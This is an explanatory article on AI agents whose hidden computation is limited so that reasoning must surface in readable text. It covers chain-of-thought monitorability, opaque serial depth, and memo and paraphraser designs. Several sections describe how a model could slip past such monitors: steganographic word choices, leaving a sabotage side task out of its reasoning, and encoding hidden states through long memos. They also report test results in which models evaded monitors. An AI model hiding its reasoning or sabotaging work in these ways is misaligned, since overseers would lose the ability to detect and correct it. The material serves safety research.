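# AI agents that limit hidden computation between steps written in natural language

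## What hidden and written computation are, and why limit the hidden part

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to work on a task over many steps, passing its output as commands to a computer, a search engine or a robot. Most of the model's computation is hidden (also called latent) and consists of operations on long lists of internal numbers, which people cannot read. The rest is written computation, in which the model writes intermediate results as text, called its chain of thought, and then uses that text as input for further computation.

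Some systems, a few in use and others only proposed, limit hidden computation. They compute briefly in internal numbers, then must state a goal, a subgoal or a chosen action in words before continuing. The argument for this limit rests on a property of the transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all current models. Its hidden computation can do many things at once but only a few one after another.

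### One sum in one pass

When a language model is told to answer 42 + 20 − 15 at once, software first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. The model converts each token into a string of numbers called an embedding. *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, an article in Quanta Magazine, explains that these numbers then go through a stack of layers, each feeding its results to the next. The last layer produces a hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass, and it normally gives one token. The program adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again. If the model gets this sum right, a single pass is enough to give 47.

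Each layer performs two operations. One transforms each token's numbers on their own. The other, attention, brings in numbers from earlier tokens but never later ones. For attention, each layer computes a key for every token (like a label to match against) and a value (the content that a later token takes up). Systems store these in a memory called the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. As explained in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, this means the hidden states over earlier tokens can hold results of real computation that later tokens can pick up through the cache, even when the earlier tokens are meaningless padding.

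In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this machinery a small sum uses by removing parts of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. For nearly the first half of the layers, they erased whatever each token had absorbed about the other numbers in the sum. They then let information pass from the other tokens to the last one for two layers before blocking it again. On sums of the form A + B − C, the intact model was right 93% of the time, and the stripped-down version still solved 94% of the problems that the intact one had solved. This suggests that the 42, the 20 and the 15 can reach the last token within two layers, and that the later layers do the adding and subtracting there. On A − B + C, however, the intact model was right less than a third of the time.

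### Wide, but not deep

Computations within a single pass can run in parallel. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59, one path makes a rough estimate of the answer, another works out the last digit, and the two then combine.

In serial computation, by contrast, each step needs the result of the one before. Anthropic also found a short example of this. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, its internal states first represent Texas and then connect it to Austin. When the researchers swapped the internal "Texas" for "California", the answer changed to Sacramento, so the second step depended on the first. A single pass can fit two dependent steps but not thousands, because each step uses some of the model's layers and the number of layers is fixed.

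*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds Google DeepMind's measure of opaque serial depth from a picture of the model as a grid, with layers stacked from bottom to top and tokens running from left to right. Hidden information can move up to a higher layer or right to a later token, but it can't move down. It can return to the bottom layer only if the model writes a token, which then becomes input to the next pass. Moving right doesn't allow a longer hidden chain, because attention also moves the information up one layer. For example, information that leaves layer 10 at token 3 arrives at layer 11 at token 50. The longest hidden chain in an ordinary transformer therefore has about as many steps as the model has layers, however long the text is.

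Extra columns still help. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models nested arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and made them answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 46% right. Repeating the problem ten times in the prompt raised this to 60%, and adding the numbers from 1 to 100 after the problem as padding raised it to 59%. Such expressions have branches that a model can work out at the same time, and padding gives it more places to do so. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* points out that padding adds room for parallel work but doesn't allow a longer sequence of steps.

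*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same division with Sudoku. A solver can fill many blanks independently in an easy puzzle, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so more processors do not help. The paper classifies fixed-depth transformers that answer without writing steps among the machines that can, in general, solve only the first kind of problem. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes *T* steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) of size *T* can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) finds that a chain adds little if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but a good deal if it grows in proportion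 to that length.

These theorems cover the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most instances in practice may have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer may be enough. So we need experiments to find how many steps a particular model can do without writing them down. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers, then a list of words, and asked for the running total. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in one turn. R1, the version of the same model that writes out its reasoning, managed over 100. Both models are now old. Addition is not inherently serial, since one can add pairs in parallel and then add the results, so the failure at four steps reflects what V3 had learned to do in a pass rather than a limit proved by the theorems. A model's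 hidden capacity can be well below the limit set by its architecture, and training can raise that capacity without changing the architecture.

### Why long reasoning has to surface

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, applies this to safety. The most dangerous things an AI system might do, such as copying itself off a company's servers or sabotaging work without detection, probably require planning, and planning requires working memory to store and reuse intermediate results. For a long enough chain of steps, a transformer can only store those results in the text it writes. It therefore has to write at least part of a long plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor can look for it.

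That only helps if the monitor can understand the text. The paper relies on the fact that models learn from human writing and so tend to use words roughly as people do. But the architecture doesn't enforce this, and the paper acknowledges that tokens could come to carry private meanings. It also leaves open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

The paper claims that models must write to finish hard enough tasks (necessity) and that they tend to write even when they don't need to (propensity). Writing "42 + 20 = 62, 62 − 15 = 47" shows only propensity if the model could have answered 47 directly, but a model that keeps a running total over a hundred words may need to write. Researchers have seen models write "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, but Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of this success in detecting cheating comes from necessity and how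 much from habit. A limit on hidden computation affects only necessity. The difference matters because habits are fragile. A model might stop writing out its reasoning if long chains of thought were penalized or if it became aware that someone was reading.

Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of task that models complete without any chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems this way that take strong students about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026),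 better pretraining and some changes of architecture raise this ability. It would be hard to ask developers to give up better pretraining, but architecture is a design decision that a limit can apply to.

### Where an agent has to write

An agent runs a model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the user's goal to the model, along with instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to print a file. If the model requests a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the turn ends.

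Much of an agent's loop is already text. The goal is text because a person typed it. The action has to be text, or at least a structured command, because a computer's shell cannot execute a hidden state. The observation also comes back as text. Subgoals don't have to be written down. Codex gives the model a tool for recording and updating a plan, but the loop continues when the model calls any tool. A designer who wanted a checkpoint there could have the program reject every action that lacks a stated subgoal.

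When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. One item holds encrypted content that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding" of the earlier conversation. Encryption hides this content from the user, whether or not it is written in language. It would count as hidden computation if OpenAI also couldn't decrypt it and read it as language, but this is unclear from the post.

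### A fixed allowance

Developers have reasons to want more hidden computation. Quanta Magazine explains that each time a model turns its hidden state into a token, it reduces a long list of continuous numbers to one choice from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, which uses computing power and may lose information. One alternative is the latent step, in which the system feeds the hidden state straight back in as the next input without producing a token. With no limit on latent steps, the model could reason at any length in "neuralese", the nickname used by Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*.

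A hybrid design lets the model run a fixed number of passes on its internal numbers before it must write a text checkpoint, which is readable text that the computation has to go through before it can grow deeper. If the model has *L* layers and may run *k* passes between checkpoints, the longest hidden chain is about *k* × *L* layers. An ordinary transformer has *k* = 1. A model with 40 layers and an allowance of four passes would have hidden chains of at most 160 layers, however long the whole task took.

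This calculation holds only if no hidden state bypasses the checkpoint. In an ordinary transformer, the key-value cache is harmless because reading from it always feeds a higher layer. With latent steps, later passes can read any states left in the cache from before the checkpoint and feed the result back to the lower layers. The hidden chain of computation then continues without passing through the text.

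Any such design, whether for a coding agent, a team of agents or a robot, faces the same three questions:

- Can the limit be specified? Someone has to give a number, and also a rule for what counts as a checkpoint. A single token, a full sentence and a summary of an hour's work are very different things to pass through.
- Can it be enforced? A limit that the wiring imposes is stronger than one that the model has merely learned to respect, and outsiders may have no means of checking either.
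- What does it cost? If the hidden steps made the system better or cheaper, rationing them gives some of that up.

### What a limit on depth leaves open

A depth limit restricts how long a hidden computation can be, but it does not guarantee that the text is truthful. In one small example, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. When they asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one and did not mention the two paths.

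A model's chain of thought can omit what influenced its answer even when the model needs that text to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using hard classification tasks that included medical diagnosis. They kept only cases in which the model, answering directly, had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer in question, so the text could not be a justification of an answer the model already had. They then compared how often the model reached the answer with a given fact about the patient in the prompt (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀). The fraction (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ is a lower bound on the share of answers reached with the fact in which it made a difference. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without, the fact mattered in at least a fifth of the right answers. On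 a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

They explain this by suggesting that a model can need text for one part of a task and not for another. It may have to write to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but it can take the patient's age or sex into account in a single pass, which leaves no trace in the text. They expect the text to be a reliable guide only when what a monitor is looking for itself takes many consecutive passes, and only if training has not pushed the model to hide or garble its reasoning. This is a conjecture, but it fits an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues, who found that monitoring was nearly perfect on tasks that probably met the first condition.

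If the conjecture is right, a depth limit helps most against long schemes and hardly at all against a bias or a snap decision to cheat, which fits inside one pass of an ordinary transformer. Separate tests are therefore needed for monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) accept the need for these tests, but also want developers to publish the depth of their models. They value depth because developers can calculate it from the architecture, training recipe and planned use before training begins, when there is no text to test.

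## Written memos and paraphrasers between hidden passes

One way to build a text checkpoint is to have the model write a short memo after its hidden passes, discard its internal states, and begin the next round from the memo alone. People have sketched such designs in informal posts on AI safety forums, as alternatives to letting models reason in neuralese. The sketches are rough, but even a more careful design would have to deal with the limit on how much a memo can hold and the possibility that its words may not mean what they seem to mean.

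### One cycle with a memo

The first sketch tries to widen the bottleneck between passes, where only one token gets from the top of the stack back to the bottom. The model would produce many tokens per pass while reasoning, then return to one per pass for the final answer, where each word needs more care. Its author had no method for this at first but later suggested adding a small language model that can read the main model's internal numbers. Each cycle, the main model would write one token, the small model would write the next five, and all six would become input to the next pass. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, would train the main model to make the right information available to the small one.

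In a second sketch, the model writes the memo during the pass. Some simple word embeddings have only 300 numbers, so the first 300 neurons of each layer could encode one word. A model with 100 layers would write a 100-word memo in a single pass. Training would push these memos to resemble ordinary text about the problem. Another model would reword the memo, the system would add the result to the chain of thought, and the next pass would start from that text.

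Both sketches keep to roughly one pass between texts, so the longest chain of hidden computation stays close to that of an ordinary transformer, but each pass leaves behind more text. A drawback of the layer-by-layer memo is that the model has to write the start before it has worked much out, since the word from layer 5 can draw on only five layers of work. If the model reaches its conclusion in layer 90 of 100, it has ten words left to state it.

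A design that first runs *k* hidden passes and then writes its memo one token at a time would avoid this, but its hidden chain would be *k* times as long. It would also have to clear those passes' states from the key-value cache. Agents already use the version with the shortest hidden chain, *k* = 1, when they replace a long conversation with a text summary and continue from there. Redwood Research points out that text summaries and stored text memories leave the longest hidden chain at one forward pass, however many of them an agent writes.

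### How much fits in a memo

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so a memo of 100 tokens carries at most about 1,660 bits. A hidden state of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers holds 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, about 79 times as much.

Both figures are upper limits, because the numbers in a hidden state may carry overlapping information and English is predictable. If each token in the memo were one of eight equally likely continuations, it would carry 3 bits, and the whole memo would carry 300. The ratio also doesn't measure how much capability is lost by using a memo, because much of a hidden state may be scratch work that isn't needed in the next round.

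Even a small budget gives limited protection against sabotage, because passing on a decision to sabotage a task takes one bit, and 1,660 bits leave room for a fairly detailed plan. A large budget is worse, since at 16.6 bits per token about 7,900 tokens could carry the entire hidden state. Redwood Research describes a system that would do this with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one turns a model's internal numbers into text and the other turns the text back into numbers. If the text between passes were long enough, the numbers would come back almost unchanged. The system would then still be reasoning in neuralese, with English serving only to encode it, and would fail Redwood Research's test for a readable checkpoint. A memo design therefore needs a limit on length as well as a rule that the memo be in words.

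### A planner, a writer and a paraphraser

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed dividing the work between a planner model, which reasons about the task, and a separate writer model, which turns the reasoning into the answer that the user sees. Forum discussions call the planner the "shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and the writer the "face". The planner's reasoning is hidden from users, but it is in ordinary text that developers can read.

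In one cycle, the planner writes a stretch of reasoning and a third model, the paraphraser, rewords it. The planner then continues from the reworded version instead of its own wording. When the planner has finished, the writer reads the reasoning and composes the answer. Developers would train the answers to be acceptable to users but would not train the reasoning this way. Because the planner and the writer are separate models, whatever the writer learns about looking acceptable should not spread to the planner.

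The alignment researcher Abram Demski (abramdemski on the forum LessWrong) thought this would make a great experiment but a poor safety method for deployed systems. He worried most about what developers would do if they found deception in the planner's text. Because they had committed not to train against it, they could only discard the model or explain away the finding, and companies have a strong financial reason to do little. He also argued that the planner would still learn to produce whatever reasoning helps a deceptive writer. If developers later dropped the writer and trained the planner to be honest, the planner might keep some of that skill where developers couldn't see it.

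Defenders of the split hope the writer can be a model too weak to scheme cleverly without help from the planner's visible text, perhaps one on the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Demski granted that a lie detector that works only sometimes is better than none.

### What rewording removes

Suppose a coding agent writes this memo: "Leap years break the date parser. Fix the February check, then rerun the tests." A paraphraser might return: "The date parser fails in leap years, so correct the February check and run the tests again." This keeps the content but removes the agent's choice of "fix" over "correct". Without the paraphraser, a model could use such choices to encode a hidden message. Twenty choices between two equally good wordings give 20 bits, enough to specify one of about a million messages in text that reads normally.

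Researchers call this encoded reasoning, or steganography, and it needn't be deliberate. Demski expected training to reinforce any pattern that helps a model reach the right conclusion, whether or not people can read it. Rewarding the model for readable text wouldn't prevent this, because readable text can still contain a hidden code.

How much of a hidden code the paraphraser destroys depends on how freely it rewords. If it always turned numbered lists into bulleted ones and bulleted lists into numbered ones, a code based on the choice of list would survive in a new form. Using bullets every time would erase it. Demski wanted a paraphraser that could say the same thing in many ways, so that hidden patterns come out random, and that the planner could not steer with specially crafted text. File names, equations and program code have to come through exactly, and a model could hide information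 in the names it gives to variables.

A faithful paraphrase also preserves any secret code that depends on the memo's content rather than its wording. If the agent mentions leap years only when it means to skip the tests, the reworded memo will mention leap years too. The memo can also be false. If an agent that is about to delete the tests writes "rerun the tests", the paraphraser will pass on the same falsehood in other words. A false memo does hinder the agent, because its next round also starts from the memo and has to work out the concealed plan again. That is a serious obstacle only if the plan took many rounds to develop.

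### Tests with reworded reasoning

No one appears to have published a working version of the layer-by-layer memo, or of the full system of planner, paraphraser and writer. Researchers have instead used paraphrasers to test existing models. If a model depends on the exact wording of the text it wrote, paraphrasing that text should make the model perform worse.

Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, took 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the version before it learned to reason at length) on the originals, and separately on the paraphrases. The two models had very similar accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Models trained to leave the chain of thought empty, or to fill it by counting to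 3,000, did poorly, so the content of the text mattered.

Roger used this to put a rough bound on how much any code in the wording could contribute. He thought it very likely that the paraphraser had broken at least a fifth of any such code. If so, the code could account for at most five times the accuracy lost to paraphrasing, or about 7 percentage points, while written reasoning as a whole added more than 50. A loss of 5 points in some future model would concern him a great deal. By the same calculation, the code could then account for up to 25 points, about half of what the reasoning adds. The bound depends on his guess that at least a fifth was broken. He also guessed that models did little encoding through content, which this test could not detect.

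Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and published the result in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. This time Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased 9,000 mathematics transcripts from an earlier stage of the model's training. Anthropic describes accuracy with the original and paraphrased chains of thought as very similar. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the system card, gives estimates from the chart of roughly 86.5% for both and 16.3% with an empty chain of thought. This is good evidence that the model did not rely on a code in its wording, at least for mathematics without tools.

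This is much weaker evidence that the text was complete. Anthropic also told its models to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work without alerting a monitor that could read their reasoning. Mythos Preview managed this about 4–5% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Claude Opus 4.6. With long reasoning, its advantage came from keeping the side task out of its chain of thought, and a paraphraser can't restore what the model never wrote. The model's training may be the cause. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's chain of thought to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, which reduces confidence that the text reflects any intent to misbehave.

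In the experiments by Roger and Anthropic, the trained model wrote its reasoning without interruption, whereas a paraphraser between steps interrupts it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested something closer to this design in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open models on problems that all of them could solve. They stopped each chain of thought at one of five points, altered it in one of seven ways and had the same model continue it eight times. The models mostly recovered, even from invented facts and unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, often after writing something like "Wait". Paraphrasing everything written so far caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, although accuracy generally stayed high.

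Von Recum and colleagues attribute that drop to lost expressions of doubt rather than to a hidden code. Normally about 15% of the sentences in a chain of thought express doubt. In the paraphrased text the share fell to about 7%, and it stayed near 8% when the model took over again. The paraphraser had removed many of the hesitations that lead a model to check its work. Seven of the models then wrote 22% to 62% less than before, while the other two wrote more than three times as much. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after a paraphrase early in the chain raised the share of problems that models usually got right by 3 percentage points, but adding it late in the chain did almost nothing. A paraphraser in a working system would have to preserve expressions of doubt as carefully as facts.

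These models had each chain of thought paraphrased once, whereas Kokotajlo's design would paraphrase at every step. Roger tried something closer to that in exploratory work and found that models were easily distracted. Just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without paraphrasing them, cut its accuracy on MATH by 7%. A commenter on his post suggested training a model to solve problems while a paraphraser keeps interrupting it, to see whether the loss in accuracy goes away. Until someone runs that experiment, it is unknown how much paraphrasing at every step would reduce a model's capability.

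### The price of rewriting

Rewriting also adds computation. When a paraphraser changes a token, the key-value cache entries for that token and everything after it no longer apply, so the model has to process the text from that token onward.

If the paraphraser rewrites only the latest 100-token memo, the model rereads 100 tokens per cycle, which is quick because it can process them in parallel. Rewriting the whole chain each time would make the model read 100 + 200 + … + 5,000 = 127,500 tokens over 50 cycles, instead of 5,000. Starting from the latest memo alone avoids that growth but loses whatever the memo left out.

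Training can also slow down. A model that learns from existing text can process a whole passage at once, because every next token is already known. With memos, the model must write each one and another model must reword it before the next round can start. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chains of thought also has to generate text in sequence, but the paraphraser adds a further delay to each round.

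The layer-by-layer sketch assumes a paraphraser as small as GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, which would need trivial compute next to a large model. Roger found it very hard to get Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much better model, to paraphrase long texts at all. With the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 10% of the paraphrases were at least 25% longer or shorter than the originals, and he left those out of his main experiment. Short memos should be easier to paraphrase, but a live system can't leave out a bad paraphrase. It has to try again or continue from a text that may have lost part of the plan.

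## Google DeepMind's measure of opaque serial depth

A rule such as "one pass between texts" limits hidden computation only if the computation within each pass is also limited. The number of layers is only a rough measure of that computation, because people can disagree about what a layer is. Normalization, which rescales a list of numbers, could count as its own layer or as part of a neighboring one, and an attention layer takes more sequential steps than a simple multiplication by weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count elementary operations using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory.

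### Circuits and their depth

A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations. It consists of gates connected by wires, with no loops. Each wire carries one number, and each gate computes a function of the numbers that reach it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate:

- an associative operation on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum
- a piecewise function of a single number, where each piece is analytic (a power series can represent it). Exponentials qualify, and so does ReLU, a function common in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero.

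All numbers have the same fixed precision. Otherwise a gate could do a huge amount of work on very long numbers and still count as one step.

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so adding more gates in parallel doesn't increase it. For example, adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs takes three, with four sums at once in the first step, two in the second and one in the third. Adding *n* numbers in pairs has a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up.

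Many circuits can compute the same function, and some are deeper than they need to be. The depth of a neural network is therefore defined as the minimum depth among circuits that compute the same function and whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters (the network's learned numbers), meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters.

Without the restriction on size, a lookup table could make any computation shallow. A table for *n* yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ rows, one for each combination of inputs, but a circuit can find the right row in about *n* levels. So a model with 300 such inputs could reason through a billion hidden steps and still have a depth of about 300, although the table would need more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe.

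The restriction makes little difference for today's transformers because they have many inputs. The smallest model discussed below, Gemma 3 1B, takes up to 32,768 tokens of 1,152 numbers each, or about 38 million numbers, so a lookup table would be far deeper than the network. The restriction would matter for a future design whose depth far exceeded its number of inputs.

Strictly, a polynomial size limit is only meaningful for a family of networks that keeps growing, since any single circuit is smaller than some polynomial. Sheffield and colleagues' version of the measure instead allows at most 10²⁶ gates, a fixed limit that is also easier to write into a rule.

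### From depth to opaque depth

To apply this to a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat everything the model does in response to a prompt as one large circuit. If the model writes 500 tokens, the circuit contains 500 copies of the network, and the output of each copy feeds into the later ones. Whoever applies the measure then marks some points in the circuit, called nodes, as interpretable. The prompt and the final output always count as interpretable, and for an ordinary model every token in the chain of thought does too.

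Each interpretable node is a function of the interpretable nodes before it. The depth of that function is the number of hidden steps in a row that went into the node, and the opaque serial depth is the largest such number:

opaque serial depth = max over interpretable nodes *u* of (min over allowed circuits for *u* of the longest path in the circuit)

For the model that wrote 500 tokens, this is the depth of a single pass, usually the last, because it reads the most text.

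Nobody has a practical way to find the minimum depth over all circuits, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound, and the network's code describes one. Upper bounds work well for enforcing a limit, because a model whose bound is below the limit certainly complies, provided that people agree on which nodes are interpretable. They are less reliable for comparing models, because a model with a higher bound may still be shallower if its bound is looser.

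### A network with a depth of 9

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. They count its depth layer by layer:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 level) and applies ReLU (1 level), for a total of 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the results (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a total of 4.
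- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the results (2), for a total of 3.

This gives 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers to eight neurons would only raise the total to 11, because each of the two sums would need one more level. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons to the original network instead would raise the total to 13.

Nine is a loose upper bound for this network. If the weights are fixed, the network computes a piecewise linear function from one number to another. The second gate rule allows any function of this kind as a single gate, so strictly by the definition, the network's depth is 1. This shortcut works only because the network has a single input.

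### The Gemma 3 models

Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google. To calculate their depths by hand, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, work from the code, and then checked the results themselves. They found that one layer, including both its attention and the processing of each token on its own, has a depth of

45 + 7 log *D* + 2 log *H* + log *F* + 2 log *T*

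Here *D* is how many numbers represent each token, *H* is the size of an attention head (one of several units that compute attention in parallel), *F* is the width of the part that processes tokens individually, and *T* is how many tokens the layer can attend to. The logarithms are base 2 and rounded up.

For Gemma 3 1B, log *D* is 11, log *H* is 8 and log *F* is 13. Of its 26 layers, 22 can use only the most recent 512 tokens, so log *T* is 9 and each layer has a depth of 169. The other four can use all 32,768 tokens, so log *T* is 15 and each has a depth of 181. The layers' combined depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 = 4,442. Converting tokens into numbers at the start and predicting the next token at the end add 48, for a total of 4,490.

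| Model | Layers | Longest context (tokens) | Depth by hand | Depth by calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,768 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Depth depends mostly on the number of layers, with 173 to 188 levels per layer.

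Longer contexts add very little opaque serial depth. Attention combines information from many tokens by summing it, and doubling the number of terms in a sum adds only one level. Each layer that sees the whole context has two such sums. One is used to turn the attention scores into fractions that add up to 1, and the other uses those fractions to average the tokens' values. Gemma 3 1B has four such layers, so doubling its context adds 8 levels, and going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 adds 40.

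These figures depend on the choice of gates. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which lets them merge several operations into one gate. They also run some normalization steps in parallel with other operations. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure of 4,490. A rule that sets a maximum depth would therefore also have to specify the gates.

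### What could fit into a few thousand steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose circuit depth partly because of a result about planning. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied problems in which each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities, and the planner wants the best result on average. They proved that these problems are P-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If they could be solved quickly in parallel, so could every problem solvable in polynomial time, which most theorists doubt. Planning under uncertainty therefore probably needs a lot of depth, but the problems can be solved very quickly in parallel when every action has a certain outcome.

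The argument that transformers need written steps depends on a similar assumption. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* assumes that TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits with many-input gates can solve, is smaller than certain classes that contain it. The paper describes this as unproven but widely believed.

These results describe how the required depth grows with the size of the problem, and they don't show that any particular plan is too long for a particular model. Suppose a planner looks 100 steps ahead in a world with 1,000 states and 16 possible actions. The standard method works backwards from the last step, and at each step it multiplies the values of the possible next states by their probabilities (1 level), adds up the 1,000 results (10), adds the immediate reward (1) and picks the best of the 16 actions (4). That takes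 16 levels per step, so the whole plan takes 1,600, which is well under Gemma 3 1B's bound of 4,490.

Gemma may still be unable to make such a plan in one pass, because it would have to learn the method and fit it into its layers. Models can do much less than their depth might suggest. DeepSeek-V3, for example, failed to keep a running total over four steps. So developers can't use a depth figure to work out how much capability a model would lose under a lower limit.

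### Which designs allow a fixed limit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work out how opaque depth grows in different kinds of system. The table below gives their results without constant factors. *L* is the number of layers, *D* the width, *T* the number of tokens and *k* the number of consecutive hidden passes.

| Design | Growth of opaque depth | What a fixed limit must cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | Layers, width and context length |
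| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | The same, but context length matters far more |
| Continuous latent reasoning | *k* *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | Also the number of latent steps |
| Text diffusion with interpretable drafts | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | Same as an ordinary transformer |
| Text diffusion with opaque drafts | *k* *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | Also the number of refinement steps |
| Persistent hidden memory | No bound in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | How many times the system can build on its own hidden memories |

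Each layer of an ordinary transformer computes a few sums over *D* numbers and a few over *T* tokens, and the hidden path goes through *L* layers.

A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next instead of using attention. The longest path can go up through *L* layers and right across *T* tokens, and each step adds about log *D* to the depth. Doubling a long text therefore nearly doubles the depth. A fixed limit on depth is still possible, but it would have to be high or the text would have to be short.

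Some recurrent designs avoid this. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, each step multiplies the old state by one quantity and adds another, and neither depends on the old state. Two steps in a row amount to a single step of the same form:

*a*₂(*a*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h* + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

This means a circuit can combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, as with a sum, so the depth grows with log *T* instead of *T*. The measure uses the shallowest circuit for a function, whatever order the computer follows. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even though developers usually run it one token at a time.

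If Gemma 3 1B reasoned through 1,000 continuous latent steps in a row, the bound on its opaque serial depth would be about 4.5 million. If it wrote text after at most four latent steps, the bound would fall to about 18,000, provided that no hidden state carried over from one run of latent steps to the next.

A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and refines the whole draft several times. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens and refines them up to 48 times, passing both a draft and some internal numbers from each step to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a bound on its opaque serial depth of 23,571 if these intermediate states count as interpretable and 608,016 if they don't. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would cut the higher figure to about a third.

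Persistent hidden memory is the hardest to limit. If a model reads a stored state at the start of each session and saves a new one at the end, then after 100 sessions that state may result from 100 or more consecutive passes, however much text the model wrote along the way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that counting how many times the model runs or writes to memory would give a bound, but probably one too high to be reassuring. A developer could instead delete the memory after a few sessions, or store only text.

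### An automatic calculator

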